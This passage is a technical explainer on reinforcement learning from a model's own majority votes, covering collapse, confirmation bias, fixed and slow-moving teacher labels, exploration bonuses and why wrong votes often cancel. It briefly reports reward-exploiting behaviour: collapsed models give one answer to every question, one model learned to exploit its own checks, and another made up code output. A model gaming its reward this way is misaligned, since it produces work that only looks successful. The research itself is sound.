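If the original model remains the reference throughout training, the optimum depends only on the original probabilities and the reward. If the wrong answer keeps winning the vote, its optimal probability stays at 0.73 however long training lasts.

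But this protection depends heavily on β. At the optimum, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.88 when β = 0.5 and above 0.9999 when β = 0.1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed much the same method as TTRL and set the coefficient to 0.001. Real training applies the penalty to individual tokens, so the scales don't match exactly, but a penalty this weak probably does little to suppress a popular wrong answer.

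The calculation also assumes that the most probable answer always wins the vote, but in practice a less probable answer sometimes wins by chance. With the starting probabilities, the right answer would win about 38% of votes held among 8 solutions and about 20% of those held among 64, if a coin flip settles ties. A few lucky early votes could therefore move the model towards the right answer on a close question. After one full round, the right answer's chance of winning a vote among 8 solutions falls to about 5%.

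### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of this result. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They make two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes, which is more plausible when the model gives many answers per vote.
- Each update makes the majority answer more likely.

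Under the theorem, the majority answer's probability approaches 1. The total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round, or 0.37 when β = 1. The different ways of reaching the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities.

Actual training takes only one gradient step per round, which moves the model part of the way to that round's optimum, so convergence is slower. An increase in every round also doesn't guarantee convergence to 1, since the increases could shrink too fast. He et al. report testing both assumptions experimentally.

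They call the effect sharpening because training concentrates probability on the answers the model already preferred, much as repeated rounds of supervised training strengthen its existing leanings. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a closely related reward, which scores an answer by how likely another solution is to agree with it. If training does little or nothing to encourage varied answers, the model converges from almost every starting point on whichever answer was most probable at the beginning.

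### From one wrong answer to the same answer everywhere

The theorem treats one question at a time, but a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, which makes a worse outcome possible. The reward is highest when all solutions to a question agree, so a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to all mathematics problems.

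Shafayat and colleagues observed this kind of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside them. On two of the sets, training with the majority-vote reward matched the best results of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply. At its peak, the model reached 75% of the final performance of training with true answers.

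As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on the easier MATH problems also led to a collapse, after more than two passes through the data.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of solutions, and nearly every setting ended in decline. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence.

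| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty (distance of each token's probabilities from a uniform distribution) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole solution | Solutions became too short |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens | Solutions filled with repeated text |
| High log probability, averaged over tokens | Solutions filled with repeated text |

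The rewards fail in different ways because they are computed differently. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favors short solutions. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while twenty give 0.12. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its average by adding tokens that are easy to predict. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so it avoids both shortcuts.

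### Which models collapse first

The results depended heavily on the starting model. Under the same majority-vote training, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The share fell to nearly zero by step 200 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model failed by step 40.

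*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed in some way under long training with rewards of this kind. That model stayed stable only with majority voting on mathematics, and training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps.

He and colleagues used the timing of the collapse to test the starting model. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were correct for seven models from three families. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. Detecting the collapse requires at least a few true answers, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none. They count a reward as correct only if it matches the reward that the true answer would give.

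### What happened to individual questions

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces them by training a model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. They used the log-probability reward, not majority voting. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model grew more confident in it.

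The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward solution was usually right. The two corrected problems started with a wrong answer, but their highest-reward solutions were mostly right, so the model already favoured good solutions even though its first answer didn't show it.

In a second test, the researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model became more confident in its mistakes on these problems but began to solve two others that it had previously got wrong. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model may have needed only a general increase in confidence, from any source, to solve them, so the result doesn't show that training on mistakes helps with problems in general.

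### Why small datasets avoid collapse

The size of the dataset also affected whether training collapsed. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and training was stable with 32 problems and collapsed with 512 on every seed.

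With 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times and soon gave only one answer to each problem. Once all solutions to a question agree, they get the same reward, so none is above average and the update stops. Shafayat and colleagues use this to explain why training is stable on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A large dataset has more questions on which the model's answers still differ, so training continues to push the model towards agreement, which it can easily reach by giving the same answer to every question.

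He and colleagues also measured how far the model had moved from its starting point. The KL divergence was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. They suggest that training on the smaller set changes the model's behaviour on those problems and leaves its general ability intact.

The most extreme test used 32 problems on which more than 40% of the original model's solutions agreed on a wrong answer. During training, each vote used only 8 solutions, so one or two votes still came out right in some early steps. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong, but training didn't collapse, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

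This result shows that a model can avoid collapse and still have confirmation bias. The model settled on a wrong answer to each of the 32 training problems, and nothing in the training could have corrected it. Its scores on the two competitions still improved, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Fixed labels and slower teachers

One way to break the loop is to collect the original model's majority answers once and use them as fixed labels throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and the model about as accurate as when it voted again at every step. The model can no longer earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because the labels differ from question to question.

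However, fixed labels limit only how far the labels can drift, so they don't help with the question with the 0.5 wrong answer. Its stored label is wrong from the start, and the model can still become almost certain of it if the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model is weak. A strong enough penalty limits how sure the model becomes.

Two simpler precautions, stopping early and training on easy problems, also helped Shafayat and colleagues. Accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same step, so true answers for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to decide when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse through three passes and gave results close to those from training on all of DAPO with true answers. They could pick the easy problems without true answers by measuring how often the majority answer appeared. Like other confidence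 filters, this method keeps the wrong answers that the model repeats most consistently.

Fixed labels can't improve as the model does. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the majority answer from a slowly changing teacher, which is a running average of the student's weights, as in Mean Teacher. The average changes more slowly as training goes on. By the paper's formula, the original model would still make up about 23% of the teacher after a 300-step run, compared with 5% if the rate stayed at its starting value of 0.99. The teacher may therefore help partly because training ends before it has fully absorbed the student's errors.

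The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| The model's own votes | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Votes on a rephrased question | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Votes of a fixed teacher | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
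| Votes of a slowly changing teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher scored 2 to 5 points higher than the model's own votes on every test and kept training stable. It still scored well below training on true answers on the three harder tests. The fixed teacher did slightly worse than the slow one on every test, so updating the teacher seems worthwhile if done slowly enough.

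### Agreement across rephrased questions

The other version of Co-rewarding uses two wordings of each question. The majority answer to the original becomes the label for the rephrased question, and vice versa. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases the questions but doesn't supply any answers. The hope is that a mistake caused by the wording of one version will not appear in the other.

If the majority answer is wrong on the original question but right on the rephrased one, swapping the labels trains the model towards the right answer on the original and the wrong answer on the rephrased version. The two questions are so similar that these updates would largely cancel, leaving neither answer much more likely than before. If both versions produce the same wrong majority answer, swapping doesn't correct it, just as cross-labelling doesn't correct mistakes that two image classifiers share.

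Training with rephrased questions remained stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Much of the benefit on MATH may have come from the extra questions rather than the swapped labels. With Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary voting gave 89.8% on GSM8K when training used the original questions and 93.5% when it used both sets. Swapping the labels raised this only to 93.7%.

### Exploration bonuses

Another approach rewards the model for giving varied answers. Hwang and Hwang worked out how strong such a reward must be, starting with a single question that has *n* possible answers. They model the pull towards variety as a term with coefficient *c* that draws the model towards giving every answer the same probability, and find three regimes:

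- If *c* is below 1/*n*, only collapsed states are stable, in which one answer leads.
- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the model ends up giving all answers equal probability.
- Between these values, the result depends on where the model starts.

With ten answers, the boundaries for the agreement reward are 0.10 and 0.28. For the majority vote with 16 solutions, they rise to 0.36 and 0.77, so a setting that works for one reward may fail for the other. In the middle regime, the further ahead one answer is, the larger *c* must be to prevent collapse, so the exploration needed is smallest early in training.

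In practice, engineers often use a bonus for rare answers instead. An answer's bonus is −log(its share of the solutions), multiplied by a coefficient *b*. Suppose seven of eight solutions agree. Each of the seven gets

1 + b × log(8/7)

and the eighth gets

0 + b × log 8

The eighth solution gets more reward when *b* × log 7 is greater than 1, which means *b* > 0.514. Above that value, the update makes the rare answer more likely and stops the model from committing completely to the majority answer. This applies whether the rare answer is right or wrong.

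The training algorithm can change this threshold. GRPO, which TTRL uses for its updates, divides each solution's push by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The threshold remains 0.514 if the bonus is added before this division. If the bonus is added afterwards, the division magnifies the majority reward but not the bonus, and a model with varied answers then needs a *b* of about 1.4 to avoid collapse.

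Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH problems, which they chose so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the answers were the same, and left out problems on which the model was nearly certain at the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed across six seeds. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to 0% to 2%. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect (62% to 77%).

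| | Before training | Majority reward alone | With a bonus of 0.6 before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 solutions is right | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model's choice among 32 solutions is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept many right answers from disappearing but removed nearly all the improvement in single solutions. In the last row, the untrained model did best. These results give little reason to train on majority votes if another model can choose among solutions, though they come from one small model and a deliberately difficult set of problems.

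Exploration also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that on a single question, an exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. If the wrong answer has probability 0.5 and two others have 0.4 and 0.1, the probabilities could move closer together, but the wrong answer would remain the most likely. In real models, the order can change because parameters are shared and training on one question affects others, but these changes don't systematically favour correct answers. Reliable correction needs information that distinguishes right answers from popular ones.

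### Checks outside the model's confidence

Some tasks make this information easy to get. In Countdown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 5 × 7 + 3 to reach 38. Finding the expression can be hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. He and colleagues had small Qwen models check their own Countdown solutions and used the verdicts as rewards, which worked much better than the log-probability reward. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, apparently because the model learned to exploit its own checks, but then recovered to above 50% while true accuracy continued to rise.

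The same model does the checking, so the method depends on how well it checks. The instruction-tuned 1.7B model started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base model succeeded with only one of them. A compiler, a proof checker or a program that evaluates the expression would not have this weakness, but many tasks can't be checked in these ways.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle as the calculation above, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round. It adds a tool to the vote and uses the tool's checks to correct the label.

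*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) replaces voting on test questions about images with training on similar questions that the model generates itself. The model chooses each answer before it creates the picture, so it doesn't need to solve the question. If the answer is "three dogs", for example, it then has to draw three dogs. Across 17 benchmarks, training the 7-billion-parameter model BAGEL on these examples improved its scores by an average of 6.39% relative to the original model, compared with 0.59% for TTRL.

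Showing the model its practice examples in the prompt, without training, gave a gain of 6.98%, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the examples. The same model also checks whether each picture matches its answer. If it miscounts dogs both when drawing them and when checking the picture, the wrong example passes the check.

The later an outside check is applied, the stronger it has to be. At the start of the one-question example, the wrong answer leads the right one by 0.5 to 0.4, so evidence that favours the right answer by more than 1.25 to 1 would change the vote. Majority voting would then reinforce the right answer. After one full round, the evidence would have to favour the right answer by 3.4 to 1, and after three rounds by 25 to 1. By then the right answer has a probability of only 0.04, and about 73% of the time a group of eight solutions would contain no right one for the check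 to accept.

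## Why many wrong votes can cancel out

Rewarding a wrong majority answer entrenches the mistake on that question. Yet training on majority answers often helps nearly as much as training on the true answers, called gold labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang try to explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, its majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions in the first batch. After 20 training steps on majority votes, the accuracy of its single solutions on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 points after training on gold labels.

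The single-question calculation treats each question as if it had its own adjustable probabilities, so it can't explain why training also improves the majority vote, which rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500 for one of the models that Zuo and colleagues trained. The vote can improve only if training on some questions changes the answers to others.

### One update for many questions

Each training step used 256 questions with 16 solutions each. For every question, the algorithm computed a gradient, the direction to move the model's parameters to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely. It added up the gradients for 128 questions at a time and updated the parameters with each total, making two updates per step. How an update changed the model's answer to one question therefore also depended on the other 127 questions in the group.

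Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's output came from that question's own gradient. In batches of 64 questions, the share was between 0.18% and 0.83% on three models. In batches of 128, it was 0.09% and 0.13% on the two models they measured. These shares understate the effect because the measure grows with the square of the step, so a step ten times as large produced about 100 times the change. If we take square roots to correct for this, a question's own gradient moves its output about 4% to 9% as far as a whole batch of 64 does. That is still small, but the same calculation gives 18% to 55% for batches of 8.

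In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one right solution. By a first-order estimate, the update from majority votes still made right solutions more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this help came from other questions, which contributed 0.075 to the agreement between the update and the direction that would make a question's right solutions more likely, compared with 0.007 from the question's own wrong vote.

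One possible reason a wrong vote still helped is that about a third of the model's early solutions had no readable final answer, and both kinds of reward gave those solutions 0. Even training on a wrong vote therefore taught the model to finish its solutions and state an answer.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The update from majority votes can differ from the gold update in size, in direction or in both:

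majority update = (1 − shrinkage) × gold update + sideways part

The sideways part is perpendicular to the gold update, and misdirection is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. Suppose the gold update moves two parameters by (10, 0) and the majority update moves them by (8, 3). The shrinkage is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 and the misdirection is 3/10 = 0.3. Training can make up for shrinkage with more or larger steps, because shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, but misdirection moves the model somewhere that gold labels would not.

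Random label errors mostly shrink the expected update. If each reward has a 20% chance of being flipped, a right solution gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong solution gets it with probability 0.2. The average difference between them falls from 1 to 0.6, so the expected update is 40% smaller but points in the same direction. In general, flipping a share ε of the rewards multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε.

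### Why unrelated errors grow more slowly

We can picture each wrong label as an arrow of length 1. Two arrows in the same direction add up to length 2, but two perpendicular arrows add up to only √2, about 1.41. A third arrow perpendicular to both makes the total √3. A language model has billions of parameters, so unrelated arrows are almost always close to perpendicular, and 100 of them add up to a length of about 10, compared with 100 if they all point the same way.

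Most real cases lie in between. Let ρ be the average alignment between pairs of arrows, which is 0 when they have no shared direction and 1 when they are identical. The total length of *B* arrows of length 1 is then

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

When ρ is 0, this is √B. When ρ is above 0, even slightly, the total eventually grows in proportion to *B*. Wilson and colleagues found an alignment of 0.022 for gold gradients on questions that Qwen3-4B-Base usually got right. The next table shows the total error as a share of the total gold update. It uses 0.022 as the alignment of the gold gradients and assumes that half the labels are wrong and that every gradient and error has a length of 1.

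| Questions in the batch | Errors with no shared direction | Errors as aligned with one another as the gold gradients are |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61% | 66% |
| 64 | 46% | 59% |
| 256 | 28% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 15% | 51% |

If the errors are all sideways, these percentages are the misdirection. It falls towards zero in the middle column but never below 50% in the last one, however large the batch. The general formula for this floor is

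ε × (error length / gold length) × √(ρ of errors / ρ of gold gradients)

where ε is now the share of questions with a wrong majority answer. Error coherence, the degree to which errors push in the same direction, therefore decides whether a larger batch can remove the misdirection. The error rate affects only how large the batch has to be, or how high the floor is.

### Measurements on five models

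To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every solution. They could then compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same solutions.

Even two gold updates from different questions don't agree perfectly, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and compared updates across them. They measured the agreement between majority and gold updates (*X*), between two gold updates (*Y*) and between two majority updates (*Z*), all as cosines, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The quantity

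X / √(YZ)

estimates how well the updates would agree with unlimited questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. Estimates can come out slightly above 1 by chance.

| Model | Two gold updates | Majority and gold updates | Corrected agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
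| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

On all five models, gradients from majority votes pointed in the same direction as gradients from gold labels, within the margin of error. The errors, meaning the differences between the two gradients, had almost no common direction. On questions that Qwen3-4B-Base usually got wrong, the errors had an average alignment of 0.0002, compared with 0.0007 for a completely random reward and 0.0066 for gold gradients. The majority-vote gradients on these questions had an alignment of 0.0093, so the wrong votes still pushed the model in a common direction even though their errors largely cancelled. That direction must have been close to the gold direction, because the errors had so little direction in common.

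The comparison leaves out questions where all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, because gold labels produce no update on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of the 256 questions, on which majority votes often still produce an update. Including them raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 but left the corrected agreement near 1 (0.985), so the votes on these questions added a lot of error but no clear shared direction.

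### Random flips and a shared rule

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by flipping them at random or by marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong solutions as correct. The table shows the corrected agreement with the gold update.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
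| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Flipping 30% of the labels according to the length rule pushed the model slightly away from the gold direction, while flipping the same number at random did no visible damage. This fits OpenAI's finding that student models overfit faster when the wrong labels followed prompt length.

However, error coherence alone doesn't predict the size of the damage. The errors in a separate reward model's scores were more aligned than those from the length rule (0.054 compared with 0.043 at 20%), yet the corrected agreement for the reward model's scores was 0.982. Presumably the component these errors shared lay mostly along the gold update, where it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

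The measurements above cover single updates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports full training runs on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with reward errors that came from a faulty checker instead of majority votes. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. Rewarding every solution that contained the word "Certainly" made accuracy stall below its normal level. Rewarding the word "python" brought accuracy close to zero, because the model began writing code and making up the code's output.

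One test by Egashira and colleagues closely matches the arrow calculation. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a set distance on either side of the true value, accuracy stalled. When it accepted them on only one side, the results were worse, especially for one of the two models, even though the checker made fewer errors at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors systematically push the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

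Errors with a shared pattern don't always ruin training. When the checker rejected right answers written in English, almost no right answer earned a reward at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. A model's response to a faulty reward can change which errors occur, so a measurement of the errors at the start may not hold later. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random errors mostly delay learning but can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and a penalty holds the model near its starting point.

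### Wrong majorities repaired through other questions

If a model's answers change mostly because of training on other questions, training should correct some mistakes on questions the model never trains on. Wilson and colleagues tested this on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer among 64 solutions was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes from other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66.

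Some majorities would change just from drawing new solutions. To estimate how many, the researchers split the trained model's 64 solutions into halves and compared their majorities. Of 55 problems with a wrong majority in one half, 4 had a right one in the other. At that rate, about 5 of the 66 wrong majorities would become right by chance. Training also turned only 3 of 68 right majorities wrong, fewer than expected by chance. The numbers are small, but they suggest that training did repair some wrong majorities.

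He and colleagues had seen a similar result when training on problems with wrong answers corrected two other wrong answers. Neither result shows that the model learned new mathematics, because it may instead have become better at using what it already knew or at finishing its solutions.

### What gold labels still add

Majority votes did much less well by another measure. The table shows the gains on all of MATH-500 after 20 steps, in percentage points.

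| Measure | Majority votes | Gold labels | Share of the gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single solution | 23.7 | 26.2 | 90% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 solutions | 2.6 | 9.9 | 26% |

The untrained model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of problems. Training on votes raised this to 77.2%, while training on gold labels raised it to 84.5%. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, while gold labels more often changed that answer. Training on votes is therefore still partly the sharpening that He and colleagues described, despite the close agreement between individual updates.

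Misdirection within a single batch doesn't seem to explain the gap. By step 20, misdirection had fallen to 0.24, and the majority update contained 98% of the gold component. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly help at step 10. Majority accuracy on the hardest problems was then 54.5%, compared with 58.2% for gold labels with the smaller batch.

Errors can also build up from one step to the next. When Wilson and colleagues added up the errors from steps 3 to 11, the total grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.594, so doubling the steps would multiply the total error by 1.51. The factor would be 1.45 for errors of the same sizes with random signs (a power of 0.540) and 1.70 for gold gradients (0.762). The difference from random signs is small but probably real (p = 0.005), and nobody knows how it would develop over hundreds of steps.

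Wrong answers also became more entrenched on the training questions. The majority-vote reward exceeded true accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start and by 15 later in the run. In training with gold labels, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

Which model produced the votes also mattered. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the questions with the untrained model's majority answers, which were right almost as often as the current model's (33% compared with 35%). The update from these labels contained only 63% of the gold component. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels make training more stable, so there may be a trade-off between stability and learning speed.

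All of this training evidence comes from one model, and the analysis stops at about step 20. Step 10 was an unexplained exception, where even two gold updates agreed poorly and misdirection rose to 0.62. Wilson and colleagues did not investigate the sharp rise in the model's entropy after step 15. They note that Qwen models can improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other families might show smaller gains.

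### Where cancellation should fail

Wilson and colleagues expect gold labels to have the largest advantage when the same error recurs across many questions, as with a widely shared misconception, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate. No published study appears to have tested either prediction directly by measuring whether error coherence rises in these cases and whether training then gets worse. Egashira and colleagues' experiments support the general idea about shared errors, but the errors they studied were rules built into a checker, not beliefs of the model.

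The closest evidence on repeated questions comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 240 passes scheduled. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, nearly all the majority answers were wrong throughout training. The share of solutions that gave the majority answer approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

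That looks like the predicted failure, but repetition can't be the only cause. On the same 30 problems, ordinary majority-vote training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.1% to 17.4% and a small mathematics model's from 8.0% to 15.2%. The model that failed started at 0.8%, so training had very few correct solutions to reinforce. Wang and colleagues didn't compare repeated problems with fresh ones or measure whether the errors shared a direction.

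He and colleagues' test on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong provides partly contrary evidence, because scores on other problems rose despite the repetition. Repetition may therefore entrench errors on the repeated questions without spreading them to others.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) names wrong pseudo-labels as the main driver of collapse, which seems to conflict with the cancellation result. But it also finds that it matters a great deal which wrong labels are corrected. Its method picks those whose rewards would change the most, and training still collapsed when labels were chosen in other ways. Wrong labels can thus cancel out in one run and cause collapse in another, depending on which labels are wrong and how long training lasts.

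### Could the same thing happen with a confidence loss?

The auxiliary confidence loss also sums gradients from many items, so some of a student's own errors could cancel out. No one appears to have measured whether they do, and the calculations here only apply the same arithmetic to the loss.

On a yes-or-no item, the error in the push on the raw score is the training target minus the gold label. Suppose α is 0.75 and the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. If the student wrongly answers "no", the target is 0.225 when it should be 1, an error of −0.775. If it wrongly answers "yes", the error is +0.775. For a parameter that raises or lowers every score equally, the errors from 50 mistakes of each kind cancel. With 80 wrong "no" answers and 20 wrong "yes" answers, the errors add up to −46.5, which makes the student more likely to answer "no" on every item. Burns and colleagues'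 rule that half of each batch must have a hardened "yes" limits this particular error.

Wrong votes wouldn't cancel out if they followed the same wrong rule. Suppose the student answers "yes" whenever an item has some misleading feature and "no" whenever it doesn't. Training on a wrong "yes" for an item with the feature strengthens the link between the feature and "yes", and so does training on a wrong "no" for an item without it. The two kinds of mistake add up even when they are equally common. Wrong answers to maths problems may be less likely to add up in this way, because they usually differ from one problem to the next.

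Errors are also less likely to cancel out within batches of 32 items, as in OpenAI's language experiments, than within updates based on 128 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated for three models that the shared part of the gold gradients overtook the question-specific part only at 37 to 66 questions. Those figures are for maths and might be quite different for classification. Errors can also cancel across successive batches, so the number of different items probably matters more than the size of each batch.

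Repeating the same items doesn't provide that variety. Suppose 1,000 items have unrelated errors of length 1. One pass gives a total error of about 32. If the student's mistakes and gradients stay the same, ten passes give about 316, whereas one pass over 10,000 different items would give only 100 for the same amount of training. The useful part of the update also grows tenfold with repetition, so the overall direction gets no worse, but it misses the extra cancellation that new items would bring. Repetition also gives the student more chances to memorise the wrong labels. This is a smaller concern for OpenAI's language experiments, which train for two epochs, than for image classifiers that train for hundreds of epochs.
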